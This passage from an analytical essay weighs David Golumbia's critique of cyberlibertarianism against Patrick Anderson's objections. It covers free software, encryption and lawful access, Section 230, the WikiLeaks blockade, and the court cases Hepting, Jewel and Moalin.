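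The older meaning justifies the label but makes it too broad. If support for private property and markets puts someone on the right, most Democratic politicians are on the right too, and the word no longer distinguishes cyberlibertarians from the people who want to regulate them. A socialist might be happy with that result, but Golumbia would have had more trouble with it, because his ideal of elected governments acting under law draws heavily on the same liberal tradition. Galloway calls that ideal "Whiggish", after the English party that championed Parliament against the Crown.

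Golumbia admitted that the word "cyberlibertarianism" could mislead people into thinking it referred only to open libertarians. He accused his other targets of adopting the right's definitions of words such as "freedom", but that alone doesn't make them right-wing.

In a 2019 review of the Bitcoin book for *The Review of Austrian Economics*, the economist William Luther argued, by Anderson's summary, that Golumbia conflated too many disparate positions and misunderstood basic economic theory. Golumbia treated swings in Bitcoin's value, for example, as a sign that it suffers from inflation. Munger answered that the swings come from speculation and have no bearing on whether Bitcoin's fixed supply protects it from inflation.

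Golumbia has a better case here than Munger allows. Most economists use "inflation" for a general rise in prices, and someone whose coins lose half their buying power faces higher prices in Bitcoin. Many Bitcoin promoters use the word for growth in the money supply, which makes inflation the central bank's fault by definition. Choosing that meaning favours one side's politics, as Golumbia said of other words, but this doesn't answer Luther's complaint about conflation.

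### The charge that the ideology is "inchoate"

Golumbia called cyberlibertarianism "inchoate". According to Anderson, he explained the term only once, by saying that leading cyberlibertarians "frequently refuse to wear their narrow politics on their sleeves". Anderson replies that this protects the charge from any evidence against it, because if cyberlibertarians hide their views, a person's denial counts for nothing and a critic has no reason to read what the person wrote. Anderson cites Golumbia's treatment of Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. Golumbia found Snowden less openly partisan than Julian Assange and the journalist Glenn Greenwald, "although that may be more appearance than fact".

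Golumbia gave a partial reply in an earlier essay, *Ciberlibertarismo* (2015). He summed up the shared belief with the slogan "computerization will set you free" and said beliefs don't have to be clear or coherent to have adherents. He was right, since many people believe that hard work pays off without having worked out what would count against it, and a critic can study that belief through the slogans they repeat.

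But someone who repeats "information wants to be free" may simply hold a vague belief, not hide a definite one. To show concealment, Golumbia would need something like a private letter that contradicts a public statement. His comment on Snowden raises the suspicion of concealment without such evidence, and Anderson's objection succeeds there. The objection is weaker against Golumbia's broader claim about slogans, which anyone can check against what activists write.

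Golumbia also made readers' resistance to his work part of his theory, arguing that digital culture separates what people believe from the evidence they accept. Galloway recalls Golumbia's exasperation in lectures and podcasts that audiences could hear so much evidence and still think well of the internet. Galloway calls this attitude "yes, but still" and gives the example of a reader who agrees about Google but still loves Gmail.

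Some readers surely do think this way. But a person can love Gmail and still believe everything Golumbia wrote about Google, just as a driver can accept the facts about exhaust fumes. A reader may also agree that May was a bigot and that Google profits from free content, but reject the conclusion because it doesn't follow. If Golumbia counts that reader's disagreement as a symptom, he repeats the mistake he made with "inchoate".

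### Who benefits from weaker oversight

Anderson also objects that Golumbia grouped corporations with activists. Golumbia's targets include Facebook, Google and Uber, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Internet Archive and the free-software pioneer Richard Stallman. Anderson contrasts this with Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which treats the corporations as the threat and the activists' technical fixes as an inadequate response. In 2009 Golumbia himself had distinguished uncritical technological optimists from people who see digital technology as the ground on which modern political struggles take place, though he disagreed with both.

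The last book keeps some of this distinction. Golumbia was most worried about groups such as the EFF that have direct histories with commercial entities, and he acknowledged that Wikipedia, Mozilla and the Internet Archive have more distant ties. He said it would be wrong to see online commenters who attack creators as part of a "nefarious plot" to enrich companies. He discussed them all together because they repeat the same slogans and companies profit from the result. This answers the charge that he couldn't tell Google from Wikipedia, but it doesn't justify giving them the same political label, since a company and its critics can oppose the same bill for different reasons.

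Publishers Weekly found the evidence for industry influence uneven. Its reviewer accepted the argument that the EFF attacks government surveillance while staying silent about companies that profit from users' data. "Silent" is too strong, because the EFF distributes Privacy Badger, a free browser add-on that blocks companies' trackers. The reviewer also noted that secret donations are hard to trace, so Golumbia relied on circumstantial evidence, such as an EFF privacy campaign that "aligned precisely with Apple's marketing strategy". The two could have aligned because Apple steered the campaign, or because Apple had noticed that privacy was popular. According to the review, Golumbia also said that Google led the defeat of SOPA, but he didn't show how the company did it or how he knew.

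Golumbia was also inconsistent about political alliances. He called cyberlibertarianism "syncretic", meaning that it draws in the left by claiming to go beyond left and right, as fascist movements have done. One of his examples was Greenwald's praise for Dennis Kucinich, a left-wing Democrat who had sought an alliance with the libertarian Republican Ron Paul against extending the Patriot Act, the 2001 surveillance law. Yet when Golumbia defended SOPA, he called bipartisanship "the real form of cooperation in democracies".

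Golumbia's best defence is in the Jacobin essay, where he complained that leftists who normally examine their allies' commitments stop doing so when computers are involved. That is a reasonable warning about joining a movement, but it hardly applies to two members of Congress who wanted to vote the same way on one law. Anderson is right to call this a double standard. Anderson goes too far, though, when he adds that Golumbia was content for the parties to pass the Patriot Act together, since the praise he quotes was about SOPA.

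The Patriot Act also shows that the dispute depends on the claim that weaker oversight serves business and the right. Golumbia called cyberlibertarianism a "less explicit outer shell of neoliberalism", the programme of free markets and deregulation. The claim that weaker oversight serves these interests is plausible for labour law and Uber, but much less plausible when a security agency does the overseeing. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King with the approval of an elected government's attorney general, and a weaker power to tap phones would have helped the civil rights movement. A critic who calls a digital cause right-wing because of its effects therefore has to say which government power it would weaken and against whom that power has been used.

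## Objections from technologists, and the dispute over his use of sources

Golumbia counted free software, encrypted messaging and Section 230 as cyberlibertarian causes. Their defenders have replies based on how the licences, the software and the law work in practice. Patrick Anderson separately accuses Golumbia of misreporting court cases and other sources.

### Free speech, free beer and copyleft

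Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, told people to think of "free" as in "free speech", not as in "free beer". He meant that users should be allowed to run, study, change and share a program, whatever its price. Golumbia thought the comparison was obviously flawed. The right to free speech, for example, doesn't entitle an audience to the speaker's notes. He also argued that if code counts as speech, it already has the same legal protection as other speech.

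He also argued that the movement had right-wing origins. He wrote that the roots of open source "do not emerge from Marx" and are closer to the anarcho-capitalism of Murray Rothbard and David Friedman, who wanted private firms to replace even the police and the courts.

Galloway, a programmer interested in open-source software, admits that parts of the book made him blanch, but he sides with Golumbia here. If the only options are Stallman's free speech and free beer, he writes, the progressive choice is the free beer. He argues that the left has always tied freedom to justice, meaning things like free health care, free education and freedom from "the tyranny of private property". He thinks Stallman's choice has harmed computing for three decades.

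Defenders of free software can answer with copyleft, a licensing rule that Stallman devised in the 1980s. A company that adds a filter to a copyleft photo editor and sells the result has to offer its buyers the improved code under the same licence, and any buyer may then give copies away. Under a permissive licence, the other main kind of open-source licence, the company could keep the filter's code secret. Copyleft therefore stops companies from selling closed versions of other people's code, which is close to the freedom from private property that Galloway wants. Copyleft software is usually free of charge as well, but price is a poor test of whether software is progressive, because Facebook and Gmail also cost nothing and their users can't inspect or change the code that runs them.

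Copyleft also depends on the state, because it is enforced through copyright law. In 2004 a court in Munich enforced Stallman's licence against a company that had ignored its terms. In his *GNU Manifesto* of 1985, Stallman suggested a tax on computer purchases that a government agency would spend on software, an idea that neither Rothbard nor Friedman would have liked.

Golumbia's genealogy fits "open source" better, a label that programmers adopted in 1998 partly because Stallman's moral language put businesses off. Eric Raymond, one of its main promoters, is an outspoken libertarian. Golumbia was also right that large companies profit from free code. Most copyleft licences apply only when someone distributes a program, so a company can run a modified version on its own servers without sharing the code. But if Galloway reads him correctly, Golumbia was wrong to take Stallman's mistake about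 freedom as evidence of right-wing tendencies, because people of any politics can choose a bad analogy.

### Encryption and the lawful warrant

Golumbia objected to unbreakable encryption, arguing that privacy in a democracy had never meant immunity from a lawful warrant. He went further in a passage that Anderson quotes, writing that every government "must have the power to surveil all telecommunications". Anderson complains that Golumbia gave no source for this. A source wouldn't have helped much, since the claim is about what governments ought to be able to do and needs an argument.

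The history is more mixed than Golumbia suggested. A warrant lets the police search a house, but it has never guaranteed that they can read what they find there, and people have long kept diaries in cipher. Similarly, in 1994 the US Congress made phone companies build wiretapping into their networks, but made them responsible for decrypting a customer's calls only if they had supplied the encryption and held the key. So at least one democracy had considered the question and partly agreed with the advocates before most people had email. Golumbia could fairly reply that few people encrypted anything in 1994, whereas phones now do it automatically, so an exception that once covered a few hobbyists now routinely affects criminal investigations.

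The technologists' main argument is that giving the police access to encrypted messages would make those messages less secure. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone locks a message and only the recipient's phone can unlock it, so the company carrying it can't read it. To obey a warrant, the company would have to keep a spare key or build a way to add the police to a conversation unseen. A spare key works for anyone who gets hold of it, including a foreign spy or a bribed employee. In 2024, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into US phone companies and, according to press reports, reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. This is a good example of someone else using access built for the police, although those systems aren't encrypted messaging apps. Encryption also matters beyond messaging, since, as Reason points out, public encryption made online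 commerce possible.

Doctorow (2025) makes the advocates' political case in *Premature Internet Activists*. The essay came out three months after Golumbia's last book, but Doctorow is answering a wider criticism and doesn't name him. He complains that people now remember the first internet activists as shills for technology companies. When a reader asked where this story came from, nobody in the discussion answered.

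His example is Apple's refusal to break its own encryption for the FBI. He supported Apple because the encrypted messaging service Signal would have found it harder to resist the same demand if Apple had given in. He says he doesn't care whether Apple "makes or loses another dime", and he attacks the company when it gives up users' privacy for profit. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an overlap between a campaign and a company's interests as proof that the campaign serves the company, but it doesn't show that the campaigners are right about encryption.

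Golumbia also claimed that encryption keeps the FBI from prosecuting cases, again without a source, according to Anderson. Anderson replied that the FBI more often lies about encryption than loses a case because of it. In 2018 the FBI admitted overstating the problem and blamed programming errors. It had told Congress and the public that encryption locked it out of nearly 7,800 devices in a year, but the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The overstatement is a good reason to distrust the bureau's figures, but it doesn't prove that the bureau lied, and a thousand locked phones could still leave serious crimes unsolved.

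The security argument shows that giving the police access to encrypted data weakens security, but not that a democracy must never accept that risk. Golumbia was right to want the decision debated in public. But someone who tells a legislature that a spare key will leak is taking part in that debate, just as Wikipedia took part in the debate over SOPA by protesting against it.

### Section 230 and the small host

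Under Section 230, if a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned him, the owner can sue the diner but not the site. Golumbia argued that this protection puts companies beyond democratic control. Critics of the law worry about cases like Matthew Herrick's suit against the dating app Grindr. Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles that sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick said Grindr ignored his complaints, and in 2019 an appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims.

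Congress wrote this immunity, though, and can take it away. In 2018 it narrowed the law for cases involving sex trafficking. Gillespie, in *Mike Masnick*, notes that Donald Trump vetoed a defence bill because it didn't terminate Section 230, and that Joe Biden wanted the section "revoked, immediately". Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left and Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley on the right all called for its reform or repeal. Since politicians on both sides have attacked the law, defending it isn't much evidence of belonging to either. Masnick, who founded the website Techdirt and is one of the people Golumbia criticised, wants to expand the immunity and give users more control over what they see.

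Doctorow argues that repeal would protect Facebook, the company that supporters of repeal most want to punish. Facebook can pay for lawyers and moderators. A volunteer who runs a message board for three hundred gardeners can't afford to defend even a lawsuit they would win, and would probably close the board at the first threat. Doctorow says the same about group chats and about servers for Mastodon, a social network run by thousands of separate hosts. If these alternatives closed, Facebook's users would have nowhere else to go.

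Doctorow exaggerates when he says that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, wants to "kill" Section 230. In 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that platforms should keep their immunity only if they have adequate systems for removing illegal material. The proposal still supports a milder version of Doctorow's argument, because Facebook already had such systems and a new competitor would have to build them.

A reader who commented on the essay proposed removing the protection only from monopolies. Another answered that Facebook would then delete every #MeToo accusation, since it couldn't check which ones might lead to a lawsuit. That would be a serious loss, but the argument about small hosts doesn't apply to this proposal, because the gardeners' board would keep its immunity. Nor does it apply to a law that made a company liable only after it had ignored repeated warnings about a dangerous user. Golumbia's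 complaint about unaccountable companies could still justify either change without full repeal.

Doctorow blames Facebook's power on governments that stopped enforcing competition law. He had already made this argument in *Barlow's Legacy*, an essay about John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the EFF and wrote the 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Golumbia considered the declaration the most famous statement of cyberlibertarianism. Doctorow replies that nobody starts an organisation like the EFF because they expect the internet to turn out well by itself.

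Doctorow gives a similar reading of a slogan by another EFF founder, John Gilmore: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." He says Gilmore was urging the engineers who ran the early network to resist censors the way they repaired broken connections, although the slogan sounds like a claim that laws can't control the internet. If Doctorow is right, Gilmore wasn't making the mistake Golumbia accused digital enthusiasts of, which was confusing what governments can do with what they should do. But the slogan still leaves unelected engineers to decide which laws count as censorship.

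### Hepting, Jewel and Moalin

Anderson has an obvious motive to find mistakes in Golumbia's use of sources. He has written a book and several articles on the cypherpunks and on WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Golumbia cited one of those articles and described such writers as a "burgeoning industry of commentators" who reinterpret the movement's origins. Anderson discloses this in his review and says Golumbia reversed the article's meaning. He also lists his own reply, titled "How I Was Accused of Fascism for Writing About WikiLeaks". However, anyone can check his claims about court cases against the courts' opinions.

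The first two cases arose from reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, which the EFF brought in 2006, customers sued the phone company for helping the agency. Anderson says Golumbia wrote that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled in *Hepting* that the bulk collection of phone records was constitutional. Anderson replies that the Ninth Circuit "never ruled on Hepting", and that the news article Golumbia cited was about a different case, *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, which he says the EFF filed in 2011.

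Both men got *Hepting* wrong. The Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) is a full opinion, dated 29 December, and the EFF itself recorded the result. But the "sole issue" before the judges was whether Congress could give phone companies retroactive immunity for helping the government. They held that it could, partly because customers could still sue the government, and they did not decide whether the surveillance was legal. Anderson also misdates *Jewel*, whose docket number shows it began in 2008. He may have been thinking of the day of the *Hepting* ruling, when the same court revived *Jewel* after a judge had dismissed it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*.

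*Hepting* is also an awkward case for Golumbia to rely on, because Congress had protected powerful companies from their customers' lawsuits, and he objected to much the same thing in Section 230.

*Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2021) doesn't support Golumbia either. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were unable to show" how the programme had harmed them. Anderson accepts this but says it was because the government had hidden the evidence as a matter of national security. In a four-page memorandum, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal injury a person must show in order to sue. They had to prove that the government had interfered with their own communications, but not that anything bad had happened to them afterwards.

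Anderson's explanation isn't the basis for the decision, because the judges said they didn't need to consider whether state secrets barred the case. He still has a point, because the court also upheld a refusal to let the plaintiffs' lawyers see the classified evidence. People can hardly prove that a secret programme collected their calls if only the agency has the records.

Golumbia carelessly confused the names of two EFF lawsuits, but his more serious mistake was treating either ruling as approval of the surveillance. For support, he could have cited the trial court in *United States v. Moalin*, which found that the collection of phone records did not violate the Constitution. He instead used *Moalin* to make a different point, which the ruling on appeal undercut.

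Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants were convicted in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, which the United States had designated a terrorist group. The main evidence was wiretap recordings of Moalin's phone calls. A few months later, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had been collecting records of who called whom, and for how long, for millions of Americans. Golumbia argued that the court had found the defendants' communications "were not used this way", and that illegally obtained intelligence would have been inadmissible.

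Anderson is right about this case, though the first half of Golumbia's claim is roughly accurate. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the wiretap evidence. But the court also held that the collection violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and may have violated the Constitution. It still found no basis in the statute for excluding the records, which contradicts the second half of Golumbia's claim. His own source, Hanna's *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* (2020), gives the finding he left out in its title.

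*Moalin* matters more to Golumbia's thesis than the other two. He presented Snowden as an enemy of democratic government and, according to Anderson, argued that the leaks had never stopped any illegal activity. Yet the NSA had gone beyond what Congress allowed, and the defendants learned about the programme only after Snowden's disclosures. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which, as Hanna says, largely ended the programme. Golumbia himself mentioned that the act had ended bulk collection. Anderson calls this only partly true because phone companies still keep the records, but those records are not an NSA database. The leak helped elected representatives regain control of an agency, and Golumbia wanted democracies to have that kind of control over technology.

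The case also shows the risk of trusting officials too readily. The FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation of Moalin without a tip from the NSA. The Ninth Circuit said the classified file contradicted any suggestion in such statements that the phone records had tainted the trial evidence.

### The WikiLeaks blockade

In his 2016 Bitcoin book, Golumbia wrote that Bitcoin let people send money to WikiLeaks even though American law forbade it. WikiLeaks had begun publishing American diplomatic cables in late 2010, and PayPal, Visa, MasterCard and Bank of America had stopped handling its money. Anderson says no law forbade the donations. The government had said in a letter to WikiLeaks that the group held the documents illegally. PayPal cited the letter when it closed WikiLeaks' account, and the other companies followed.

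The public record supports Anderson. In January 2011 a congressman asked the US Treasury to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, which would have made donations illegal. The Treasury declined because it lacked evidence that the group qualified. The United States later prosecuted the group's founder, Julian Assange, but the charge he pleaded guilty to in 2024 concerned obtaining and disclosing secret documents. Iceland's supreme court ruled in 2013 that Visa's local partner had to resume processing donations to WikiLeaks.

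In this example, Bitcoin's users got around a decision by a few private companies. No legislature had voted on that decision and no American court had ordered it, so the example doesn't show users defying "perfectly valid law", as Golumbia needed it to. One might have expected a critic of corporate power to object to the companies' decision. The mistake doesn't affect his argument about the Federal Reserve and the John Birch Society, which depends on what Bitcoin's promoters believed about money.

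### Snowden's memoir

Anderson counts about forty pages on Snowden in Golumbia's last book, with no citations to anything Snowden wrote, including the memoir *Permanent Record* (2019). Golumbia criticised Snowden for attacking the government and not powerful defence contractors, but the memoir has a chapter criticising national-security contracting. The missing citations don't prove that Golumbia never read the memoir, but he should have told his readers about the chapter even if he found it unconvincing.

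Golumbia's treatment of Assange has a similar fault. He wrote that Assange had intervened in an American election "through cooperation with Roger Stone", an adviser to Donald Trump, and cited a *New York Times* article. According to the article, newly released records "shed no new light" on whether the two men had been in direct contact before the vote. Anderson says this contradicts Golumbia, but the article leaves the question open, so it only fails to support him.

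Anderson often claims more than he can show. He calls some of the errors "outright fabrications", which implies intent, but everything he documents could result from haste or from reading sources only for agreement. He says he traced dozens of sources across every chapter and found the same problems in almost every case, but the examples in his review come mostly from the pages on Snowden, Assange and surveillance, the subjects he knows best and cares most about. He calls the chapter on the printing press "perhaps the only decent chapter in the book" and reports no false citation in it. Still, the errors he proves are too serious for anyone to repeat Golumbia's account of a court case without reading the opinion.
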